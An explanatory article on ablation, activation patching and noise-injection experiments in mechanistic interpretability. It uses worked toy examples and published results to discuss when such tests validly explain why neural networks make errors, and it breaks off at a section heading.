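# Ablation and noise-injection tests of why neural networks make errors, and when their results are valid

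## What ablation and noise tests are, and what they are meant to show

In ablation and noise injection, a researcher alters the internal activity of a trained neural network as it processes an input and records how its answer changes. An ablation replaces the output of one part of the network with a value that carries no information about the input, while noise injection adds random numbers to the internal activity. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Some other methods in the field only observe the network.

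Researchers often use these experiments to explain a network's mistakes. If removing a part of the network corrects a wrong answer, that part may have caused the error, but several other situations give the same result. Telling these possibilities apart has become a practical problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a growing need at the AI company Anthropic for root-cause analysis of unwanted behaviour in its models. Lindsey also reports a growing concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models improve, which makes it more urgent to develop and evaluate monitoring methods that inspect the model's internal activity.

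### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current AI assistants. A transformer language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are". A model that continues with "is" has matched the verb to the nearest noun instead of the subject, a mistake people also make. The rest of this section uses this example, with made-up numbers.

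The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer changes a vector only by adding to it, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. Attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers make these additions. An attention head takes a weighted mix of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, transforms it, and adds the result at the current position. This can carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", where the model has to choose the verb. An MLP layer transforms the vector at a single position and adds the result there.

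Researchers also intervene on smaller units, such as a single neuron inside an MLP layer or a direction (a fixed pattern across the numbers in a vector). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so removing it may remove several things at once.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by a fixed matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The useful number for studying errors is the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of its strongest rival. If the correct answer is "are", with a logit of 9.0, and its strongest rival is "is", with a logit of 9.5, the margin is −0.5 and "are" gets about 0.61 (e^−0.5) times the probability of "is".

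The residual stream is a sum and the final multiplication is linear. The logits therefore split into one term per component, a decomposition that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out in full. The same holds for the margin *m*:

m = d₀ + d₁ + d₂ + …, where d_c = (u_are − u_is) · o_c

Here o_c is the vector that component *c* adds at the final position, u_are and u_is are the columns of the final matrix for the two words, and d₀ is the term for the starting vector. Suppose one head carries the subject's grammatical number and contributes +1.0, another head follows the nearest noun and contributes −1.2, and everything else together contributes −0.3. The total is −0.5, so the model outputs "is". Transformers rescale the stream before the final multiplication, so the sum is exact only if that scale is treated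 as a constant.

### Three ways to intervene

To ablate the nearest-noun head, a researcher runs the model on the prompt but replaces the head's output with zeros, with its average over a dataset, or with its output on another randomly chosen prompt. The choice of replacement can change the result. Using zeros removes the −1.2 term, so the margin should rise to +0.7 and the model should output "are". The +0.7 accounts only for the head's direct contribution. Later layers take the altered stream as input and may respond to the change, and the measured effect includes any such response.

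Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a deliberately chosen second prompt. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The keys to the cabinets" and copy the nearest-noun head's output into the original run. This changes one thing the head might be tracking, whether the nearest noun is singular or plural. If the head does track this, its contribution should rise from −1.2 to about +1.2, and the margin should rise to about +1.9. Patching can test a guess about what information a component carries, while ablation tests only whether that information matters.

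In noise injection, the researcher adds random numbers to the original activation, usually with an average of zero and a chosen spread. Suppose the noise is added to the residual stream at the final position, just before the last multiplication, and changes the margin by an amount with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the noise is normally distributed, a margin of −0.5 turns positive in about 16% of runs, so the model gives the right answer in those runs even though nothing has repaired it. A correct answer with a margin of +0.5 goes wrong equally often. Replacing an activation with random numbers is an ablation, because it removes the original signal. Barez and colleagues list Gaussian noise, matched to the statistics of the layer, among the possible replacement values.

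For both ablation and patching, Barez and colleagues define the effect of an intervention as the score on the ordinary run minus the score on the altered run. With the margin as the score, ablating the nearest-noun head has an effect of −0.5 − 0.7 = −1.2. A negative effect means the component was making the score worse. They also define a necessity score, the fraction of average performance lost when the component is removed. If the score is the margin, this ratio is not meaningful on errors, because the starting margin is negative. Here the formula gives 1 − (0.7 / −0.5) = 2.4, which cannot be a fraction of performance, so plain differences are safer.

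The word "ablation" has an older use in machine learning that is easily confused with run-time ablation. In a typical ablation study, engineers leave out part of a design, retrain the model from scratch, and compare the two models' accuracy. This can show that the part helps a network learn the task, but it gives little information about what the part was doing in the original network, because the retrained network may have found another solution. Run-time ablation leaves the weights unchanged and tests what the trained network depends on for a particular input. The two methods can easily give different results, because a network may rely completely on a head and yet do just as well if trained without it.

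### Three explanations of an error

A model might write "The keys to the cabinet is" because some component pushes it towards the wrong answer, as the nearest-noun head does in the example. If so, removing that component should raise the margin on the prompts where the model errs. Adding zero-mean noise to the component's output should instead make the margin vary more without changing its average much.

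Alternatively, the information the model needs may never reach the position where the model uses it. The vector at "keys" may mark the word as plural while no head copies that information to "cabinet". In that case, removing the head that normally does this, or adding noise to its output, should affect these prompts no more than doing the same to a comparable head. Patching is more informative here, because replacing the head's output with its output from a prompt where the transfer works should correct the answer.

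Another possible explanation is that the information arrives but is imprecise. This fits best when an answer depends on a quantity, such as the sum of the digits in one column of an addition, which produces a carry if it reaches ten. The network's estimate of the quantity varies around the true value, and the network makes an error when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold. In a deterministic network, which always gives the same output for the same input, this internal noise varies between inputs but not between runs. If this explanation is right, adding noise should produce more errors of the same kind, first on inputs close to the threshold, and removing the component that carries the estimate should lower accuracy overall.

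Two of these can be true at once, and a single experiment may then mislead. Suppose the information that "keys" is plural never reaches the position where the model predicts the verb, and the nearest-noun head determines the verb only because nothing opposes it. Ablating that head might well produce "are", if the model favors "are" by default, and the result would look like clean evidence for a wrong push. But the subject's number would still be missing, and the same ablation would cause errors in sentences where the nearest noun happened to give the right verb.

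### What each kind of evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not support claims at the next. The paper uses the example of refusal, in which a model declines harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then the layer has an effect on refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will be the same on new kinds of attack.

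In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half allowed a stronger reading than the method behind them could support. The figure is rough because a language model did most of the annotation, under human oversight, and the coding relied on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some writers use loosely. It measures wording, so it does not mean that half the findings were false.

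Studying errors requires a finer scale with five steps: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. The nearest-noun head can illustrate each step.

**Correlation.** A researcher notices that the head's output is larger on prompts where the model picks the wrong verb. This is worth following up, but it is weak evidence that the head causes the error. A singular noun just before the verb might increase the head's output and cause the error through a separate mechanism.

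**Decodability.** The researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, and it recovers the number of the nearest noun from the head's output. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. As Joshi and colleagues point out, the same probe would succeed on a network in which the information is only a by-product. Probes can also test the missing-information explanation. Finding the subject's number at the final position is good evidence that something tracking it reached that position, but a probe that fails may only have been too simple to extract it.

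Ablating the head raises the margin by 1.2 on average across many prompts of this type. This intervention effect is causal, but it is specific to those prompts and that replacement value, and it does not show that the head is the only source of the error. Joshi and colleagues treat the claim that a given prompt would have produced a different output without the component as counterfactual, and they require a model of what stays fixed to support it. That seems too demanding for a deterministic network, since anyone can rerun the same prompt on the same weights with the head removed and compare the outputs. Their caution does apply to a broader claim that researchers usually care about more, that the model would have been right without the information about "cabinet". Other components may still carry that information after the head is removed.

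**Specific causal contribution.** Overwriting almost any large component changes something, so ablating the component under test must affect the target behaviour more than ablating matched controls does, and more than it affects unrelated behaviours. For the controls, Barez and colleagues recommend random components of the same size. For the comparison with unrelated behaviours, they propose a specificity score, which is the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If ablating the head moves the margin by 1.2 on verb agreement, 0.2 on naming capital cities and 0.1 on closing brackets, the score is 1.2 / 1.5, or 0.8. Equal effects on all three would give a score of 0.33, and general damage would then be the more likely explanation.

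**Mechanistic role.** The strongest claim states what the component computes and how that leads to the error. For this head, the claim would be that it gives most weight to the nearest noun, picks up that noun's number, and adds a vector favouring the matching verb. A single ablation cannot establish this, because removing a head that favoured "is" after any noun would give the same improvement. Patching can distinguish the two accounts. If the head tracks number, patching in its output from "The keys to the cabinets" should reverse its contribution, and patching in its output from "The keys to the drawer" should leave it about the same. If the head has a fixed preference for "is", neither patch should change its contribution. Even an account that passes such tests is seldom complete. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit (a set of connected components) typically explains 60–80% of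 behavioural variance.

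## What replaces the removed activity

The result of an ablation depends on both the component and the value that replaces its activation. If we replace the output of the nearest-noun head from the earlier example with zeros, the head pushes towards neither verb, but if we use its output from a different sentence, it pushes towards whichever verb matches the last noun in that sentence. Two researchers can therefore ablate the same head on the same prompt, with code that changes the right activation, and still disagree about how much the head matters.

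### Four replacement values

The standard methods differ in the value they substitute for *a*(*x*), the component's activation on input *x*.

| Ablation | Replacement for *a*(*x*) | What it tests | Typical distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Whether the network needs anything at all from the component | Removes constant contributions that later layers rely on |
| Mean | The average of *a* over a dataset | Whether the component's variation across that dataset matters | The average may be a value that the component never produces |
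| Resample | *a*(*x*′) for a random other input *x*′ | Whether the network needs this input's value or any realistic value will do | Inserts information about *x*′ |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest average loss | How well the rest of the network can do without information from the component | The constant may bring unusual mechanisms into play |

Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They classify all four methods as total ablations because the replacement is statistically independent of the current input. Adding Gaussian noise to an activation is only a partial ablation in their terms, since the sum still depends on the input. Mixing the original value with the replacement is also a partial ablation, and varying the proportions controls its strength.

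The relation between the first three methods is easiest to see when the margin depends linearly on the activation. On inputs that share a correct answer and a strongest rival, write m(x) = b(x) + w · a(x), where b(x) covers everything else in the network. Subtracting the altered margin from the original one gives these effects:

- zero ablation: w · a(x)
- mean ablation: w · (a(x) − ā), where ā is the average activation
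- resample ablation: w · (a(x) − a(x′))

The effects of zero and mean ablation differ by w · ā, the same number for every input. Resample ablation has the same average effect as mean ablation, but its effect varies with x′. An answer that stays correct under mean ablation by only a small margin will therefore become wrong for some random draws of x′.

A toy network shows how much the constant can matter. It sorts inputs into two equally common classes, positive and negative. It computes the score *s* = A + B − 5 and labels an input positive when *s* is above zero. Head A outputs +5 on every input. Head B outputs +1 on positive inputs and −1 on negative ones, so *s* is +1 or −1 and the network is always right.

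Zero-ablating head A lowers the score by 5, to −4 or −6, and the network answers "negative" to every input. Zero-ablating head B changes the score by only 1, to zero, so head A ranks first by change in score. Mean ablation reverses the ranking. Head A always outputs 5, so replacing its output with its average changes nothing, while head B's average is 0, so the score again changes by 1. Resampling head A also has no effect. Resampling head B leaves the score unchanged if the replacement output comes from an input of the same class, and flips the answer if it comes from a different class.

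Head A carries no information about the class, but the network still needs it because the threshold is set to account for its +5. Zero-ablating head A can therefore mislead someone who studies errors. If the network sometimes answered "positive" on negative inputs, the ablation would correct all of those errors, but only because the network would never answer "positive" again.

Mean ablation removes information about the current input but keeps the base rate. If 80% of the inputs were positive, head B's average would be 0.6, and the ablated network would always answer "positive" and be right 80% of the time. If the sample is too small, the average can even identify a single input. Li and Janson had this problem because they averaged separately at each token position and their prompts differed in length, so the average at the last position of the longest prompt was that prompt's own activation.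 They solved it by pooling the late positions.

Zero is a neutral replacement value only if the network was trained to treat it as one. Some networks are trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero at each step, so later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. Li and Janson consider retraining a network with dropout to make zero ablation more accurate, but note that this changes the network under study. Dropout also favors spreading the same computation over many components, which makes each one harder to study.

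### Deleting information and inserting false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the output. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, so later layers respond as they would to a different input or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If an ablation only deleted the component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of one half. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones, would then be log 2, or about 0.69. If the ablation instead substitutes the component's value on the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. In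 their view, only the damage from deletion measures the component's importance.

Using the average avoids pushing the network towards one particular input, but it can still cause spoofing. Li and Janson show that the average is the best possible constant if the loss is squared distance and the output depends linearly on the activation, through a linear map that varies independently of the activation. Real networks, however, are highly nonlinear. Suppose a component outputs −1 or +1 equally often and later layers use only its absolute value. Its variation then doesn't affect the output, but mean ablation replaces it with 0, which changes the absolute value from 1 to 0 on every input. Resample ablation correctly finds no effect.

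Optimal ablation uses the constant *a*\* that keeps the altered network closest to the original on average:

a\* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(x; a), M(x) ) ]

Here M(x) is the network's ordinary output, M(x; a) is its output when the component's activation is *a*, L is the loss, and E is the average over inputs. In the absolute-value example, +1 and −1 are both optimal and give a loss of zero. For a real network there is no formula for *a*\*, so Li and Janson start from the average activation and improve it by gradient descent.

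No other total ablation can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. If the replacement is random and independent of the input, its expected loss is a weighted average of the losses of individual constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. Li and Janson conclude that any extra loss under another total ablation comes from spoofing, because the optimal constant gives a lower loss without providing any more information about the input.

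### How far the methods disagree

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using a task called indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary". Li and Janson ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers separately. As a reference, they used a matched-prompt replacement, which takes the activation from the same sentence with different names.

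| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with matched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the optimal constant, and mean ablation about three times as much. The methods also rank components differently, and zero ablation's ranking is furthest from the reference's. The reference is not a ground truth, because it keeps most of the prompt's information and adds other names, which can conflict with what the rest of the network has computed. Its average loss is more than eight times that of optimal ablation, but the two are close for the median component, so a minority of components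 must account for most of the gap.

The choice of replacement also matters for circuits, because the usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it at once. A low loss means the circuit can reproduce the behaviour by itself. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections on the same task. The loss was 32% lower with optimal ablation than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with mean ablation, and 88% lower than with resample ablation.

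The choice of ablation method can change how good a known circuit looks. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit Li and Janson found for this task had a loss only 29% lower than that of a same-sized circuit earlier researchers had traced by hand, which makes the hand-traced circuit look nearly complete. Under the other methods, they found circuits with fewer connections and a loss 84–85% lower than the hand-traced circuit's. On a second task, the reductions were 42% under optimal ablation and 70–84% under the other methods. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, since the hand-traced circuits come from detailed study of the mechanism. But that assumes the hand-traced circuits are right, which is what a circuit score is supposed to test.

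Ablation results can also disagree because some tests remove whole components and others remove single connections. Ablating a component changes the input to every later component that uses its output, while ablating a connection changes the input to only one later component. A circuit made up of specific connections can therefore get a different score if a researcher tests it by removing whole components.

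One weakness of optimal ablation for research on errors is that the replacement constant may activate a mechanism that the network does not normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it is unlikely on complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. However, trained networks do contain backup components that become active after an ablation, which weakens their argument.

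The other weakness is in the choice of loss. Li and Janson choose the constant that minimises the distance to the model's original output, so on a prompt where the model errs, they choose it to preserve the error. If the error disappears anyway, that is not because the constant was chosen to remove it. Minimising the distance to the correct answers would in effect train a small repair, and any improvement could come from that training rather than from removing a faulty component.

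### Different methods for different questions

Some researchers would say that each ablation defines a different task, so the methods do not really disagree. Zero ablation suits a search for everything GPT-2 needs to produce "Mary", including whatever makes it output a name at all, because it also removes the contributions that all prompts of this type share. Mean ablation over similar prompts leaves those contributions in place, so it is better for finding what selects "Mary" over "John" once a name is due. On this view, a set of prompts has no single correct circuit until someone specifies how to remove the rest of the network.

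In the toy case, head A keeps the score in the right range and head B separates the classes, so each ranking is right about a different role. Most questions about errors concern the second role, because a researcher usually wants to know why the model gave this wrong answer instead of the right one on inputs where both were plausible. Replacing the removed activity with activity from similar inputs suits these questions because it keeps everything else about the situation fixed.

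The dataset used to compute the average matters as much as the formula. Suppose head A adds +5 only when a name should come next, which happens in one context out of a hundred. Its average over ordinary text is 0.05, so mean ablation with that average is almost the same as zero ablation. If a paper reports "mean ablation" without naming the dataset, readers can't tell what replaced the head's activity.

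Even so, different purposes don't explain every disagreement. It would be wrong to conclude from zero ablation that head A detects the class, however the task is interpreted. If a replacement produces an internal state that later layers never learned to handle, the output may also reveal little about how the network works on ordinary inputs.

### Internal states that ordinary inputs do not produce

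An off-distribution state is a combination of activations that no ordinary input produces. Li and Janson argue that such states alone cannot invalidate an experiment. The other neurons in a layer usually come close to determining each neuron's value, so almost any change to a single neuron produces an off-distribution state. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how easily interventions produce these states and when the states undermine an experiment's conclusion.

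Their simplest proof needs only two neurons. Suppose the pairs of values the network produces for some class fill a disc of radius *r*. With the centre as the origin, one state lies at the right-hand edge, (r, 0), and another at the top, (0, r). Taking the first neuron's value from the first state and the second neuron's value from the second state gives (r, r), which is √(r² + r²) = √2 · r, or about 1.41*r*, from the centre. This pair lies outside the disc, even though each of its values occurs inside it.

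The general theorem covers any number of neurons. Swaps of this kind always stay within a set of states only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex shapes, which have no holes or dents, only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition. Any other convex shape, such as a disc or a tilted ellipse, contains two states whose swap lands outside it, though such swaps can be a minority. For states spread evenly over a disc, only about 9% of random swaps land outside.

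Resample ablation of a single neuron is this kind of swap, so the theorem applies to it. Mean ablation of both neurons moves the state to the centre of the disc, which is a natural state. If the natural states formed a ring instead, none of them would lie at the centre.

Grant and colleagues then measured the effect in real models with three common techniques. One adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. Another replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses activations as sums of a few features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns directions along which swapping activity between two inputs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. The models were Llama models from 2024 or earlier with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Grant and colleagues measured the earth mover's distance, which is the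 average distance the altered states would have to move to match the natural ones. For all three techniques, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural states. They stress that this does not show the techniques are invalid. They did not measure zero or mean ablation.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

They consider divergence harmless to many claims if it does not affect later computation. The clearest case is a change *v* in the null space of the next weight matrix *W*, the set of changes that *W* turns into zero. Adding *v* to the activations *h* gives W(h + v) = Wh, so the next layer's input is unchanged. Divergence can also be harmless when later layers use only the sign of a quantity. Lowering that quantity from 3 to 0.5 may produce a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

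Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A change can leave a layer's output unchanged but still alter the individual products of weights and activations inside the layer, which can mislead someone studying those products.

Harmful divergence activates what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural states. One of their examples is a small network with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three units:

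u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network outputs "yes" if the three units add up to more than zero. In the "yes" class, the natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). In the "no" class, they are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is zero for all four states.

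To turn a "no" into a "yes", a researcher adds the difference between the two class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). In this state the first two units are zero and the third is 0.5, so the network outputs "yes" through a unit that no natural state activates. Adding the same vector to (0, 0, 1, 1) also produces a "yes", but through u₁, which is active in natural "yes" states. Both outputs match the researcher's hypothesis, and only the internal activity shows that the first is spurious.

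As a test, Grant and colleagues move the altered state to the nearest point among the weighted averages of natural "yes" states. The "yes" produced by u₃ then disappears, which they interpret as confirmation that divergence caused it. But the "yes" produced by u₁ also disappears, so the test does not distinguish the two cases. Both altered states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero. That point is the plain average of the two natural "yes" states, yet the network answers "no" to it. Mean ablation can fail in the same way because it also replaces activity with an average.

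A divergent state can also look normal until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer and a context signal to the example. After the intervention has activated u₃, any context signal above 0.75 produces the third answer, whereas natural states require a signal of at least 1. Nobody can test every context, so they recommend reporting how far the altered states diverge and repeating the intervention in several contexts.

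They also outline a more direct check. The researcher finds the natural states closest to the altered one, isolates the part of the altered state that lies outside the variation among these neighbours, and adds that part to many natural states. If the outputs hardly change, the divergence was probably harmless, although the test can miss effects that appear only in untested contexts.

Their remedy is a training penalty for methods such as DAS. The penalty grows with the distance between the altered state and the average of natural states that have the variable values the intervention is supposed to produce. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the intervention less successful. On an artificial task with ten classes, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced the divergence along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and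 over 99% of the altered outputs still matched the prediction. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence correlated with better results on classes that the method had not trained on.

The remedy reduces both harmful and harmless divergence, and Grant and colleagues say that it does not guarantee the removal of hidden pathways. It needs natural inputs with the right combination of variable values, which they had to generate specially for the Llama test. It does not help with zero or mean ablation, which involve no training. Because the target is an average, it may not be a natural state, as happened in their own small network.

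### Switching on a dormant pathway

Off-distribution states are most misleading when they produce the result a researcher hoped for. Grant and colleagues describe a unit with the output y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, in a network where h₁ and h₂ are always equal and so cancel out. Suppose a positive y means "yes", and the network wrongly answers "no" on the state (3, 3, −1, −1), where y is −1. The −1 comes entirely from h₃ and h₄, but zero-ablating h₂ raises y to 2 and corrects the error, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that h₂ caused it. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

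Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a closely related problem is common when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Patching along a direction *v* of length one changes the activation *h* to

h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

where h′ is the activation on the second input. Everything at right angles to *v* stays as it was. For the patch to change the output as intended, the activity along *v* must differ between the two inputs, and later layers must respond to *v*. Makelov and colleagues show that *v* can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. One differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other could affect the output but is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies on ordinary inputs.

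Their example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x). The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so h₁ has no effect, and h₂ is always zero. If the original input is x = 1 and the second input is x′ = 5, patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output is the same, but here it changes because the difference in h₁ makes h₂ nonzero, and h₂ plays no part in the ordinary computation.

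They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. To choose the right name, the model relies on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send this information to heads in layers 9 to 11, and that the MLP layers contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions lie in its null space, where activity cannot affect later computation.

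The scores below are the percentage by which a patch reduces the difference between the two names' logits. At 100% the difference is zero, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which is the intended effect of the patch. For the residual stream, the null space is an approximation based on the three most important later heads.

| What the patch replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
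|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The null-space part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the residual stream, patching the direction works about as well as patching the whole activation, and the effect does not depend on the direction's null-space part. In the MLP, patching the direction has a large effect, although patching the whole layer does not shift the output as intended. Most of the direction's effect there depends on its null-space part, which cannot influence the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is strong evidence that DAS can create a pathway instead of finding one, because a random layer has learned nothing about names.

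### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activity usually varies partly within the null space of later layers, so a direction that captures this activity faithfully will often have a null-space part. If removing that part eliminates most of the effect, the loss would then reflect the network's geometry and would not show that the direction is false.

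To show this, they apply the test to h₃, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine pathway in the copying network. The part of h₃'s direction outside the null space is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part retains only 20% of the effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5 and h₃ fails the test.

The 20% depends on how the calculation scales the vector. Wu and colleagues use (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching along the vector's direction, which means rescaling the vector to length one. The patched activation is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and removing the null-space part of any direction that affects the output leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test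 works. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that its labels are artificial, because rotating the hidden units exchanges the roles of the genuine and the misleading direction.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer to the other name in only 4.2% of cases, in a model that gets about 92% of these prompts right. They see this as a failure to find any structure. They add that a measure based on logit differences can show a large effect when behaviour hardly changes. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference between the names but doesn't change the answer.

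Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component that reliably removes half of the difference is important even if it never reverses the answer alone. This seems right for studying errors, where the margin is often so small that a modest change can decide the outcome. In GPT-2 the average difference was about 3.5 logits, far more than in the example with 0.505.

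Wu and colleagues' criticism of a further experiment, on factual recall, is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only force one particular answer and would probably fail on other facts. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024), the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues report that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both this version and the reply. However, overfitting cannot explain the GPT-2 result on names, because the test prompts used different names, objects and sentence templates from the training prompts.

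The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names and got similar results: the patch succeeded in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups still disagree about whether a pathway that only an intervention activates counts as part of the network's mechanism. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as interesting evidence of latent causal structure, which is a reasonable position for someone who wants to know what a network could compute.

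A pathway that was inactive when the network made an error cannot have caused it, so a researcher who corrects an error by patching a direction should also patch the whole component. If that has no such effect, as with the MLP in layer 8, the correction probably came from activity that the patch created. The component might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel out, which the patch separated. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible as a general explanation, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

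## Redundancy and compensation inside the network

Ablating a component can leave an answer unchanged even though the component helped to produce it, because another component does the same job or takes it over. A component is *necessary* for an answer on a given input if removing it, while the rest of the network runs as usual, changes the answer. It is *sufficient* if it can produce the answer without the other components that might also do so. A single ablation tests only whether the component is necessary, given how the rest of the network behaves after the removal.

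### Two causes of one answer

Suppose heads A and B both carry the information that "keys" is plural. Each outputs 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and a later layer turns their outputs into the margin of "are" over "is":

m = 2 · min(1, A + B) − 1

For a plural subject, A + B is 2, the layer caps the sum at 1, and the margin is +1. Removing either head leaves the margin at +1, and removing both lowers it to −1. Either head alone is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If the later layer computed m = A + B − 1.5 instead, the margin would be +0.5, and removing either head would make it −0.5. Both heads would then be necessary, and neither would be sufficient alone. Removing one head at a time would detect both heads in the second network and neither in the first, although both networks use both heads.

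An error can have two causes, either of which is enough to produce it. If two heads both copy the grammatical number of the nearest noun, a researcher who ablates one may still get the incorrect "is" and wrongly conclude that the ablated head did not contribute to the error.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the experiments' assumption that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Philosophers have long known that this idea fails when an effect has several sufficient causes. In overdetermination, for example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and each rock is enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither throw caused it to break. In pre-emption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have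 broken it only if hers had missed.

Backup components in neural networks create cases of pre-emption. Mueller argues that ordinary ablation would find the first cause and miss the backup. This is true only when the backup compensates partially, because full compensation leaves the output unchanged and ordinary ablation then misses both.

One remedy is to inject activity as well as remove it. In the first toy network, a singular subject gives A = B = 0 and a margin of −1. Setting A to 1 raises the margin to +1, which shows that A alone is sufficient to make the margin positive. Varying the inputs also helps, because a neuron for geographical terms and one for political terms may look interchangeable on questions about countries but behave differently on other questions. Testing every combination of components is impractical, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and almost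 half a million triples.

It is unclear how often true overdetermination occurs, and there is much better evidence for pre-emption. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

### How researchers found self-repair

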